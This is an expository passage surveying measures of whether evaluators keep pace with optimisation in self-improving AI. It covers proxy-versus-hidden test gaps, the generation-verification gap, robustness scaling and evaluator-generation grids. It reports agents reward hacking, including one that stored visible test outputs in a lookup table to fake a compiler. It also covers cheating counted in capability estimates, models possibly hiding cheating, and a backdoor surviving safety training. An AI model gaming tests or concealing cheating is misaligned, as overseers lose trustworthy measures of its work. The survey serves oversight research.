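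Error margins have the same weakness as agreement rates. Developers can run a verifier on cases with known outcomes and choose a margin wide enough to cover, say, 90% of its errors. But the margin keeps that coverage only while new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. Training a model against the verifier changes that distribution, so a margin set before training may no longer cover 90% of errors afterwards.

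The survey suggests scoring the same behaviour a second time with a panel of verifiers that the policy never trained against. At each checkpoint, developers take the runs that the training verifier passed and record what fraction the panel rejects. They can also calculate how much of the improvement is real:

share of gain confirmed = (rise in panel score) / (rise in training verifier's score)

Suppose the training verifier's score rises from 40 to 70 and the panel's from 38 to 50 (invented numbers). The panel then confirms 12 of the 30 points gained, a ratio of 0.4. A ratio of 1 means that the panel confirms the whole gain, and a negative ratio means that the panel's score fell while the training score rose. The ratio is unstable when the training score has barely moved, so the survey recommends also reporting both differences. The panel also has to make different mistakes from the training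 verifier, or it will confirm gains that are not real. According to the survey, nobody has yet measured how far agreement and real improvement diverge in robots trained this way.

### Proxy gain minus true gain

The most direct measure of the gap is the proxy score minus the true score on the same candidates. To see whether the gap is growing, developers subtract the gain in the true score from the gain in the proxy score over the same period. They need the saved candidates, the proxy scores that guided the search, and a trusted evaluation that the search did not use.

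*SpecBench* measures the gap as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. In one task, an agent had to write a C compiler. It instead stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, a gap of 97 points. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because its visible score was higher.

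The gap is useful only alongside the true score, because a compiler that does not work at all fails both sets of tests and has a gap of zero. The "true" score also comes from an evaluator, so the measured gap depends on what that evaluator covers. Under human supervision, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote another C compiler, of 186,000 lines, which passed an established suite of over 900 test programs. On *SpecBench*, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, so the gap would have almost disappeared if the hidden tests had contained only valid programs.

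An appendix to *SpecBench* reprints an earlier study by the same four researchers at Weco AI, a company that develops research agents. They used this measure to track agents built on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 as each spent 100 steps improving a piece of code. At each step, the agent edited the code, ran a public evaluation and used the result to choose what to work on next. The researchers then ran a private evaluation that the agent could not see.

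The tasks came from two benchmarks. In the 43 from KernelBench, the agent had to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor. The public score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the private score was the training speed of a whole model that used the kernel. In the 10 from ALE-Bench, which covers problems such as scheduling and packing, the public score used a limited set of test cases and the private score used the full hidden set. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the public score improved but the private score did not.

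By that definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench optimisations were reward hacking. The agents did not change during these runs, but the gap widened as they searched for longer. The share of KernelBench tasks with a public improvement exceeded the share with a private improvement by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. In the later *SpecBench* experiments, on much larger programs, the worst gaps often grew with more search, but the typical gap stayed fairly flat under one of the three search strategies.

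The headline figures include runs in which the agent sometimes reviewed its own history for signs of exploitation. Without any review, the rates were 78.5% on KernelBench and 44.1% on ALE-Bench. Reviewing after each new best public score lowered the KernelBench rate to 59.1% but raised the ALE-Bench rate to 64.8%. Reviewing after a random 15% of steps also lowered the KernelBench rate, but reviewing after 10% or 20% did not. This pattern has no obvious explanation, so some of these differences may be noise.

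The study's category of "reward hacking" also includes more than cheating. Suppose an operation takes up 2% of training time. A kernel that genuinely doubles its speed shortens training by only 1%, which measurement noise can easily hide, and the study would then count the kernel as reward hacking. The distinction may not matter much to someone deciding whether to keep a change, because the change is of little use either way, but it matters to anyone who reads 73.8% as a rate of deliberate exploitation.

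Models can also rank differently by hacking rate, the share of tasks they hack, than by the size of the gap. Without self-review, GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest hacking rate on KernelBench (70.5%) but the largest average gap between public and private improvement, while Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate (84.0%) and the smallest average gap. The margins of error on the gaps are wide, but a developer who records only the rate could miss a few very large failures.

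### A lineage in which reward hacking fell

Later work from the same company, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), points the other way. It describes a system that rewrites the code of a research agent. Each rewritten agent works on a fixed set of AI research tasks with a fixed budget, and the system keeps the rewrite if its solutions score better on average than the best agent's so far. In one eight-day run, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

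Srikanth and colleagues then tested three agents from this lineage on kernel tasks, which had not been used in selection. The original agent hacked 55% of them, version 47 hacked 39%, and version 85, the last one accepted, hacked 32%. The company's production agent, the product of two years of human work, hacked 39%.

The two studies used similar tasks but varied different things:

| | *SpecBench* appendix | Srikanth and colleagues |
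|---|---|---|
| What changed | Number of search steps | Version of the agent |
| Length of search | 10 to 100 steps | 20 steps |
| Underlying model | Three frontier models | Gemini 3 Flash |
| What counted as hacking | Faster alone, but no faster in training or failed there | Over 2% faster alone, but less than half the speed-up survived in training or the kernel crashed |
| Result | Gap between public and private success rose from 26.4 to 57.8 points | Hacking rate fell from 55% to 32% |

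The results are compatible because the appendix measures the effect of letting one agent search for longer, while the lineage study compares newer agents with older ones over the same search time. For example, version 85 might hack less than its ancestor after 20 steps and still hack more after 100 steps than after 20.

Comparing the percentages directly could mislead, because the appendix and the lineage study define reward hacking differently. A kernel that runs three times as fast on its own but speeds up training by only 20% counts as a success in the appendix and as reward hacking in the lineage study. A kernel that runs 1% faster on its own and makes no difference in training counts as reward hacking only in the appendix.

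The most plausible explanation for the fall is how the system chose its rewrites. Each agent saw only a public score while it worked, but the system judged it on private data. Exploiting the public score would not have helped an agent get selected, so selection favoured agents whose results carried over to the private data. The appendix agents lacked this correction because the public score alone guided their search. To test this explanation, researchers could run the same system with selection on public scores and see whether hacking still falls.

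Srikanth and colleagues do not identify which rewrites were responsible. Every code-writing prompt in Version 85 includes an instruction to prefer robust solutions, because a hidden data set will determine the final score. Version 85 also includes a rule against choosing lucky high scores, but when the researchers replayed that rule over the test runs, they found it had never changed the agent's choice. Another rewrite fixed a scoring script that crashed on all its test cases whenever one failed. The fix was useful, but it means an agent under evaluation could change how part of the evaluation ran.

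The sample is only 38 combinations of a kernel and a model to train. The percentages correspond to 21 hacked combinations for the original agent, 15 for version 47 and 12 for version 85. The fall from 21 to 12 is reasonable evidence of a real change, though some combinations share a kernel and so are not independent. Version 85 and the human-built agent differ by only three combinations, which could easily be chance.

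### The compute needed to fool an evaluator and to harden it

A gap on one set of candidates does not show how much harder the optimiser would have to work to widen it. Researchers in adversarial robustness, the study of models under deliberate attack, measure this by comparing two costs. One is the computing power an attacker needs to make a model fail at a chosen rate. The other is the computing power the defender has spent on adversarial training, in which the model learns from examples that attacks have produced, with the correct labels attached. If *A* is the attack compute and *D* the defence compute, the quantity of interest is the slope

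*s* = (change in log *A*) / (change in log *D*)

at a fixed rate of successful attacks. With a slope of 1, both sides can double their spending and the success rate stays the same. With a slope of 0.5, a defender who spends four times as much only doubles the attacker's cost.

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), first released in 2024. It mostly studies classifiers, which are simple evaluators that decide, for instance, whether an email is spam or which of two answers is more helpful. The models ranged from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters, small by 2026 standards. Attack success was defined as the share of correctly classified examples that the model got wrong after the attack.

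Before adversarial training, larger models were often but not always more robust than smaller ones. On the spam task, one attack succeeded more often when model size increased fifty-fold. Adversarial training helped models of every size, and on several tasks five rounds reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but used more compute in total.

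Howe and colleagues compared attack compute with defence compute on the spam task, holding attack success at 2%. For every model size the slope was below 1, so an attacker could keep up with a defender while increasing compute more slowly. But for the same amount of defence compute, larger models took more compute to attack. If that trend continued, a large enough model would take more compute to attack than to defend. This is an extrapolation, and the slope within each size still favoured the attacker.

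Which of these results matters more for a self-improving system depends on how its developers build the evaluators. If they keep one evaluator and repeatedly train it on the latest exploits, the slope for a single size applies, and the evaluator falls behind an optimiser whose compute grows at the same rate. If they use a larger model as the evaluator in each generation, the shift between sizes may offset that shortfall.

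Canale (2026) reanalysed the public data from these experiments in the October preprint *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, registering the analysis plan before examining any outcomes. Canale used the formula *B* = *aN*^α to study how the compute needed for defence grows with model size, where *B* is the compute needed to reduce attack success to 10% or less and *N* is the number of parameters. The compute for pretraining (the initial training on general text) was proportional to *N* in these models, so an α below 1 means that defence takes up a shrinking share of total compute as models grow.

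Across eight model sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the defence compute needed grew in proportion to model size raised to the power α, where α was 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much defence compute, which agrees with Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models need more. Pretraining compute grew faster, so defence compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute at the smallest size to 0.03% at the largest.

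The result only narrowly met its preregistered standard. Canale had planned to conclude that "scaling helps" if the upper end of the interval, adjusted for eight related analyses, was below 0.9, and it was 0.89. The training recipe also differed between sizes, with 60 rounds for the smallest model and five for the largest. There was some sign, short of statistical significance, that the exponent is higher at larger sizes, in which case an estimate from small models would be too optimistic for large ones.

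Canale's exponent also assumes a fixed attack. It describes how the resources needed to withstand that attack change as the evaluator grows, so it cannot be used to predict whether the evaluator or the optimiser wins if both grow. Howe and colleagues' slope allows both sides to use more resources, but only for one model size at a time. A self-improving loop changes model size and both sides' resources at once, which neither study measured.

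In a separate pilot, Canale measured how much training it took to correct other faults in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The exponent was −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky stated dispositions. The exponent for sycophancy, or agreeing with the user regardless of the facts, was 0.89 but too uncertain to classify. The results suggest that no single exponent covers every weakness, though these faults are in a model's own behaviour rather than in its verdicts on other models' work.

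The pilot also tested a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A trainer who knew the trigger could remove the backdoor with 128 to 256 examples, but without that knowledge, it survived general safety training at four of the five sizes tested. The effort needed to harden an evaluator may likewise depend mostly on whether anyone has found the exploit.

To compare the effort needed to attack an evaluator with the effort needed to defend it, researchers need many versions of the evaluator with different amounts of adversarial training, and attacks on each version at many levels of effort. They also need to know that the attack has not changed the correct answer. This is easy to ensure for spam but much harder for an essay or a program, where a change that fools the evaluator may also improve the work.

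The main weakness is that the measurements cover only the attacks the researchers tried. A better attack might fool the evaluator with much less compute. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, the slope was even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in adversarial training. The attacker in these experiments must also spend compute again on every email, whereas a model in training may need to learn an exploit only once to use it on many problems.

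### The spread between scoring rules

When a system sometimes cheats on a test, developers can compare its scores under different rules for counting the cheating. METR reports a model's capability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it reported a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how cheating was counted.

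An invented example shows how the rule can have such an effect. A model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 50 hours. It completes four honestly, passes three by cheating and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the calculation excludes the cheated attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The first rule puts the 50% point below 50 hours, and the other two put it above. If the success rate declines only slowly as tasks get longer, a modest change in the rate moves the 50% point a long way.

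The simplest summary of the spread is the highest estimate divided by the lowest, which is at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This takes the least work of the three measures because it needs no new runs, only a record of which attempts involved cheating. If all the cheating has been detected, the strictest and most lenient rules also give rough bounds on what the model can do. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had been closed, while counting cheating as success credits it with work it did not do.

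However, undetected cheating counts as honest success under every rule, so it adds nothing to the spread. A model that learns to hide its cheating could therefore bring the estimates closer together while the evaluation gets worse. The ratio also depends on the scale. In the example above, success rates of 40% and 70% differ by less than a factor of two, but the corresponding horizons could differ by far more. The highest figures are the least certain, because a test suite would need many tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, to measure a horizon of that length well.

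The spread on one system shows how much its estimated capability depends on how METR treats cheating. To show that evaluation was falling behind, METR would need to apply the same rules to successive models on the same tasks and find that the spread was growing.

### Evaluator versions against system versions

All of these measures are harder to interpret when the evaluator changes between generations. If the reported score rises, the system may have improved or the new evaluator may be more lenient. If the number of detected exploits rises, the system may be cheating more often or the new evaluator may be detecting a larger share of the exploits.

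Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, recommend separating these causes by changing one thing at a time. Developers can hold the evaluator fixed and compare successive systems, or hold the candidates fixed and rescore them under several versions of the evaluator. For the first comparison, Gong and colleagues define the change in risk as

Δ*r* = *r*(*S*ₜ₊₁; *J*\*, *E*\*) − *r*(*S*ₜ; *J*\*, *E*\*)

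where *r* is the measured risk, *S*ₜ is the system at step *t*, and *J*\* and *E*\* are a reference evaluator and environment that stay the same. A positive value means that the measured risk has risen, though it does not prove that the latest update was the cause.

Both comparisons fit in one grid. Developers save a sample of candidates from each generation, score every sample with every version of the evaluator, and use an audit to establish how many candidates are correct. The grid below uses invented figures. Each cell gives the evaluator's pass rate minus the share of candidates that are correct, in percentage points. Each generation was optimised against the evaluator with the same number, and the cells for these pairs are in bold.

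| Invented numbers | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 (50% correct) | **4** | 3 | 2 |
| Generation 2 (60% correct) | 12 | **5** | 3 |
| Generation 3 (66% correct) | 22 | 14 | **9** |

The first column shows that Evaluator 1 overrates each generation by more than the one before. The developers stopped using Evaluator 1 after the first generation, so this does not by itself show that they are losing ground. The bottom row shows that the evaluators have improved, since the error on the same candidates falls from 22 points to 14 and then 9, but that improvement alone does not show that evaluation is keeping pace.

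The bold diagonal shows the gap widening from 4 to 5 to 9, so the evaluators improved but the optimiser improved faster. If the diagonal had been 4, 4 and 3, the evaluators would have kept up, even with the same numbers in the rest of the first column.

The share of correct candidates rose by 10 points and then by 6, while the current evaluator's pass rate rose by 11 points and then by 10, from 54% to 65% to 75%. Developers who looked only at the pass rate would see steady progress and miss the slowdown.

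The cells to the right of the diagonal show how newer evaluators rate older systems. They are useful when an evaluator starts to detect a new kind of failure, because the failure may have been present all along, as Gong and colleagues point out. But they have the same weakness as an ordinary agreement test. Generation 2 never trained against Evaluator 3, so the 3 points in that cell may understate how much Evaluator 3 would have overrated Generation 2 after such training.

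Without an audit, developers can still compare the evaluators. Evaluator 1's pass rate exceeds Evaluator 3's by 2 points on the first generation, 9 on the second and 13 on the third. The growing disagreement is a warning, but it does not reveal any error the two evaluators share. On the third generation, it reveals 13 points of Evaluator 1's 22-point error and none of Evaluator 3's 9-point error. Canale proves the related result that an audit that raises no false alarms may make a system look better than it is but never worse.

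Most of the effort in building the grid goes into the audit, since rescoring saved candidates is usually easy. One set of trusted labels covers a whole row, so three generations need three sets, however many evaluators the developers compare. If nearly all the errors are wrong acceptances, telling a 5-point gap from a 9-point one takes roughly 400 labelled candidates per generation. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many, so a slowly widening gap could go unnoticed for several generations.

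## Whether verifiers improve as fast as search

The grid in the last section used invented figures, but several research groups have measured parts of a similar grid using real models. Some kept the verifier fixed and changed the generator (the model that writes the answers), some did the reverse, and a few changed both. Others kept both models fixed and drew more answers from the generator.

A self-improving loop may do all of this at once, so the experiments that change generator and verifier together are the most direct evidence on whether verification keeps pace over successive generations. The other experiments help explain why it might or might not.

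Nearly all the results come from models that date from 2025 or earlier, so the direction of an effect is more informative than its size. In all but one of the experiments, nobody had trained the generator on the verifier's verdicts, so a verifier would probably do worse inside a training loop.

### The generation-verification gap

A model that attempts a problem many times will often get it right at least once, but a verifier still has to pick out a correct answer. The generation-verification gap measures how often a correct answer is available but not picked. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues define it in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) as the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct, minus the share for which the verifier picks a correct one. The gap is zero if the verifier always picks a correct answer when there is one,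 even if the generator fails on most problems.

In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B answered each question 100 times, using four sets of questions on mathematics, science and general knowledge. On average, the model's first answer was correct for 68.4% of questions, and at least one of the 100 answers was correct for 91.9%. Majority voting, which picks the most common answer, was correct for 72.2%. It therefore improved on the first answer by 3.8 points, whereas picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have improved on it by 23.5 points.

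Some of those correct answers are lucky guesses. Three of the four sets are multiple-choice, and a model that guesses will often pick the right option at least once in 100 attempts. The share of questions with at least one correct answer therefore overstates what the generator can do, especially when *k* is large.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the name in a nearly opposite sense, for the rise in accuracy when a verifier filters a model's answers, so a large gap is desirable. That rise is called the gain from verification below.

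### How much a verifier adds

When a verifier accepts or rejects each answer separately, three numbers determine how good the accepted answers are. One is *p*, the share of answers that are correct before any checking. The others are the true-positive rate (TPR), which is the share of correct answers the verifier accepts, and the true-negative rate (TNR), the share of wrong answers it rejects. Out of all the answers, the verifier accepts *p* · TPR that are correct and (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) that are wrong. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

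*p* · TPR / (*p* · TPR + (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR))

Some invented cases show how the numbers interact:

| Correct before checking (*p*) | TPR | TNR | Correct among accepted | Gain | Fall in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 77% | 47 points | 68% |
| 80% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 97% | 17 points | 86% |
| 80% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 86% | 6 points | 29% |

The top row represents a weak generator whose errors are easy to spot, and the bottom row a strong generator whose errors mostly get past the verifier. The gain drops from 47 points in the top row to 6 in the bottom row. About 30 points of this drop occur because the strong generator makes fewer errors. It is right 80% of the time, which leaves at most 20 points to gain, so even a verifier that still caught 90% of errors could add only 17 (middle row). The remaining 11 points of the drop come from errors that are harder to catch.

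A shrinking gain is therefore weak evidence that verification is falling behind. The fall in the error rate is a better guide because it accounts for how many errors there were to remove. In the bottom row, that fall is also much smaller.

Developers who look only at the accepted answers could easily miss the problem. The share of those answers that are correct rises from 77% in the top row to 86% in the bottom row, so the training data for the next generation becomes more accurate even as the verifier goes from missing one error in ten to missing six in ten.

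### Stronger generators with the same verifier

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough experiment of this kind. The experiment used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, each as both a generator and a verifier, which gave 225 pairs. The questions were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions. All had known answers, which the verifiers did not see. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning and then judged the generator's answer correct or incorrect.

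Verifiers caught errors much less often when the generator was strong. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The rate at which verifiers accepted correct answers changed much less. It was already over 70% for most verifiers and rose somewhat for stronger generators.

Zhou and colleagues compared rejection rates only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts, so the tendency of strong generators to fail on harder problems doesn't seem to explain the result. They attribute it to the kinds of errors the generators make. A weak model's wrong answer often contradicts itself, contains an arithmetic slip or stops without reaching a conclusion. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the answer looks sound. They used GPT-4.1-mini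 to search nearly 99,000 wrong answers for the more obvious kinds of error, and found that these were rarer in answers from stronger generators.

Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the drop from 68% to 17%. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer and may share misconceptions. That cannot explain the whole drop, because the trend held for nearly every verifier, including those from other developers. Some of the answer keys may also be wrong. In those cases, a strong generator's correct answer counts as an error, and a verifier that accepts it is marked wrong. Faulty keys could explain part of the drop, but it would take a great many to explain all of it.

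Zhou and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models in a mode where they reason at length before giving a verdict. The extra reasoning helped them catch errors on easier problems, but they too caught fewer errors from stronger generators.

Song and colleagues found the same trend in older models from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. With the verifier fixed, the gain from verification shrank as the generator grew. On its own, this could just mean that larger generators made fewer errors to remove. Zhou and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they measured rejection rates only on wrong answers.

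Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) appear to have found the opposite in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used tests as the verifier on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises that each have an original set of tests and a much more thorough extended set. They counted a program as wrongly accepted if it passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Among programs that passed the original tests, the share that were wrong fell almost linearly as model ability rose, across several model families.

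The two findings are compatible. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejects, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the table above, the verifier rejects 90% of the weak generator's wrong answers and only 40% of the strong one's. Yet 23% of the weak generator's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 14% of the strong one's, because the weak generator makes many more errors.

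This limits what a weak model can achieve by trying again. Its accuracy cannot exceed the share of its accepted programs that are correct, however many programs it writes. If a stronger model's first attempt is right more often than that, the weak model can never match it. Stroebl and colleagues found that several models could not match GPT-4o for this reason. This result, like a similar one from *SpecBench*, is mildly encouraging for a self-improving loop, unless training has also taught the new generation how to pass the old tests.

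Verification can also make generators look closer in ability. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the answers of Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B. The larger model's lead in accuracy fell from 10.3 points before checking to 2.5 points afterwards. Comparing two generations of a model on their verified answers may therefore understate how much the model has improved as a generator.

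### Stronger verifiers with the same generator

A better verifier usually helps. Song and colleagues found that, with the generator fixed, larger verifiers produced larger gains from verification. Zhou and colleagues scored verifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, on which random guessing scores 50%. Overall, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own ability to solve the problems.

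On problems of medium difficulty, verifiers that were better at solving were also better at checking, with correlations above 0.9. But on hard problems, meaning those that few of the 15 models could solve, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% in mathematics as solving ability increased, and barely rose in the other two subjects. In one band of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but they were about equally good as verifiers.

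This is probably because a model asked to check an answer often solves the problem itself and compares the results. Zhou and colleagues examined cases where GPT-4o had rejected a correct answer. On hard problems, it had made a mistake in its own solution in 39% of these cases.

This method of checking can do worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always chooses a wrong one. It will reject every correct answer, because none matches its own. If the generator's wrong answers are evenly divided between the two wrong options, the verifier will accept half of them. Its true-positive rate is then 0% and its true-negative rate 50%, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. Something like this happened on the hardest reasoning questions, where the verifiers scored below 50%.

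A verifier that has to solve the problem again has no advantage over the generator. It will be most reliable on problems the generator already gets right and least reliable on problems at the limit of current models' abilities. In a self-improvement loop, accurate verification matters most on the problems at that limit, because those are where the next generation of models could improve.

Developers can also strengthen verification by combining many weak verifiers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, which combines 33 open reward models and AI judges, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The verifiers' success rates differed by as much as 37.5 percentage points, so a plain average gives the bad ones too much influence. Averaging the ten top-ranked reward models on a public leaderboard gave 69.1% accuracy, hardly more than the 68.4% from taking the generator's first answer.

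Weaver instead gives each verifier a weight according to its estimated accuracy, and it needs very few labelled answers to do so. The method relies on how often the verifiers agree. If two verifiers make their mistakes independently, the chance that both accept an answer is

P(both accept) = *p* · *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *p*) · *b*₁*b*₂

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the rates at which they accept correct answers, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ the rates at which they accept wrong ones. Anyone can observe the left-hand side without knowing which answers are correct. A small labelled sample, covering about 1% of the questions, gives an estimate of *p*. Every pair of verifiers supplies another equation, so 33 verifiers give 528 pairs with which to estimate 66 unknown rates. Weaver first drops the least useful verifiers, then finds the rates that best fit all the equations. It uses them to calculate how likely each answer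 is to be correct, and picks the likeliest.

With 100 answers per question, Weaver was right 87.7% of the time, which cut the gap from about 20 points under majority voting to about 4. The weak verifiers evidently provided a lot of information that a plain average didn't use.

In practice, the verifiers' mistakes are probably not independent. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions. They also tried fitting Weaver separately to easier and harder questions, grouped by the observed proportion of correct answers, which a developer without labels would have to estimate.

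Even a single model makes partly different mistakes when it checks answers by different methods. Song and colleagues had Qwen-2 72B check its own answers by three methods. Each method alone produced a gain of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three produced a gain of 3.7 points.

### More attempts, or more checking

If a new generation uses extra compute only to try more answers, its results may get worse. Stroebl and colleagues showed this with a scoring rule in which a correct program scores 1, a wrong program that passes the tests scores −*c*, and returning nothing scores 0. If an accepted program is correct with probability *a*, its expected value is *a* − *c*(1 − *a*), which is positive only when *a* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good (*c* = 4), accepted programs must be correct more than 80%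 of the time for their expected value to be positive. The weak generator in the table above, at 77%, would fall just short.

With *c* = 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even though compute was free. The best limit is low because models solve the easy exercises within a few attempts, and on the hard ones that remain, a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong. On any given exercise, the tenth attempt is no more likely to be wrong than the first.

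The effect was much weaker for some models, including the Code Llama family, and the researchers could not explain why. Most of the wrong acceptances came from a minority of exercises with poor tests, so improving those tests might achieve more than any change to the search.

The number of attempts also matters when a verifier steers the search. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared guided search with repeated sampling, in which the generator writes complete solutions with no guidance. The generators were Mistral and DeepSeekMath, each with 7 billion parameters. At each step of the guided search, the generator wrote several possible continuations, a verifier scored them, and the search continued only from the highest-scoring ones. One kind of verifier estimated the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, and the other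 judged whether each step was correct.

Guided search started well ahead but fell behind as each method produced more solutions. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, guided search with the verifier that judged steps led by over 20 points when each method produced one solution. The lead was gone by 16 solutions, and at 32 guided search was about 5 points behind. On MATH, a set of competition problems, guided search with the verifier that estimated success lost its lead at 4 solutions and was about 20 points behind at 32.

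The reversal was worst on difficult problems. On the easiest level of MATH, search guided by the same type of verifier took DeepSeekMath from 12 points ahead with one solution to 3 points behind with 32. On the hardest level, it went from 7 points ahead to 24 behind. When the training data for both generator and verifier left out the hardest level, guided search went from 1 point ahead to 33 behind. This last case most resembles a self-improving loop, because the verifier in such a loop has to judge work on harder problems than any it was trained on.

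Yu and colleagues attributed 77% to 89% of the failures they analysed to the verifier, which had discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. More attempts could not help after that. Plain sampling does not discard partial solutions, so it kept finding correct answers to new problems.

However, this comparison counts a problem as solved if any of the solutions is correct, so plain sampling never had to choose one. The experiment shows that an unreliable verifier can discard correct answers during a search, but it doesn't show that people would get better final answers without verifiers. The guided search lowered the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, which is the first of the two shares in the generation-verification gap.

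Weaver's results suggest that verification need not level off so early. Saad-Falcon and colleagues increased the number of answers per question from 1 to 1,024. Majority voting and other standard methods stopped improving after the first few answers, while Weaver continued to narrow the gap between generating a correct answer and identifying it. Weaver used a lot of compute because it ran more than 30 verifiers on each answer. A 400-million-parameter model trained to imitate Weaver's scores retained about 98% of its accuracy with far less compute. The researchers trained and tested this model on questions from the same sets, so it may do less well on unfamiliar ones.

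Where checking takes little effort, it can also be a better use of compute than further searching. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) studied agents that look for obscure facts on the web. They used 100 questions from the BrowseComp benchmark and measured effort by the number of search-tool calls.

With majority voting over eight attempts, an agent using the model GLM-4.5 answered 35.7% of the questions correctly. Searching further, by going from 8 attempts to 32, raised this to 40.8% and took about 560 more calls per question. Having GLM-4.5 check the original eight answers instead raised it to 45% with about 100 calls. Each 100 calls added about 0.9 points when used for searching and 9 points when used for checking. Similarly, the model K2 went from about 10% to 15% with 370 more calls for searching, or to 18%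 with 77 for checking.

With only 100 questions, a difference of four or five points in final accuracy could be chance, though the difference in the number of calls is hard to attribute to chance. The advantage of checking also depends on the search having produced correct answers. GLM-4.5 got 67% of the questions right at least once in 32 attempts, 26 points more than majority voting got right. Once checking had closed most of that gap, further calls would be better used for more searching.

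### Generators and verifiers that improve together

None of the comparisons so far follows a system in which the generator and the verifier both get stronger. Song and colleagues came closer by having each model check its own answers, so a larger model was both a better generator and a better verifier. They tested Qwen, Llama and Yi models on GSM8K and MATH. Each model wrote 128 answers per question, scored them, and kept the highest-scoring ones.

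They measured the relative gain, which is the fall in the error rate shown in the last column of the table, averaged over questions. When the models reasoned before giving a score, the relative gain rose steadily with pretraining compute, roughly in proportion to its logarithm. Larger models removed a larger share of their own errors, so on this measure verification improved faster than search. The absolute gain, in points, showed no such trend.

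The smallest models gained nothing from checking their own work. Song and colleagues think these models were too poor at reasoning and following instructions to act as judges. Part of the upward trend may therefore reflect a one-time gain as models reach basic competence at judging.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues found a similar pattern. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers and Weaver combined verifiers of up to 8 billion parameters, accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for majority voting. With Llama 3.3 70B and verifiers of up to 72 billion parameters, it was 87.6%, compared with 71.6%. Weaver therefore made about 30% fewer errors than majority voting at the smaller scale and 56% fewer at the larger. The larger set-up also combined more verifiers, so the greater reduction may not be due to model size alone.

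Zhou and colleagues report a less favourable result. They compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers for weak, medium and strong generators, and found that the choice of verifier mattered less as the generator got stronger. With strong generators, neither verifier added more than about 10 points. This is partly because strong generators make fewer errors, but both verifiers also caught a smaller share of those errors. In this case, replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o did not make up for the improvement in the generator.

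These findings may differ because the generators had improved in different ways. Song and colleagues compared models with different amounts of pretraining, which is broad and could plausibly help with both answering and checking. Later training on a particular kind of task may improve only the answers. The clearest example is Tongyi DeepResearch, a model designed for long web searches. It answered 43% of the BrowseComp questions in a single attempt, against 19% for GLM-4.5, but Zeng and colleagues found that it was a poor verifier. When they gave it 16 attempts per question and used GLM-4.5 to check its answers, accuracy rose to 69%. One model is not much evidence for a general rule, but self-improving loops mostly train on particular tasks that they can score. If the rule holds, their verifiers will not improve automatically along with their generators.

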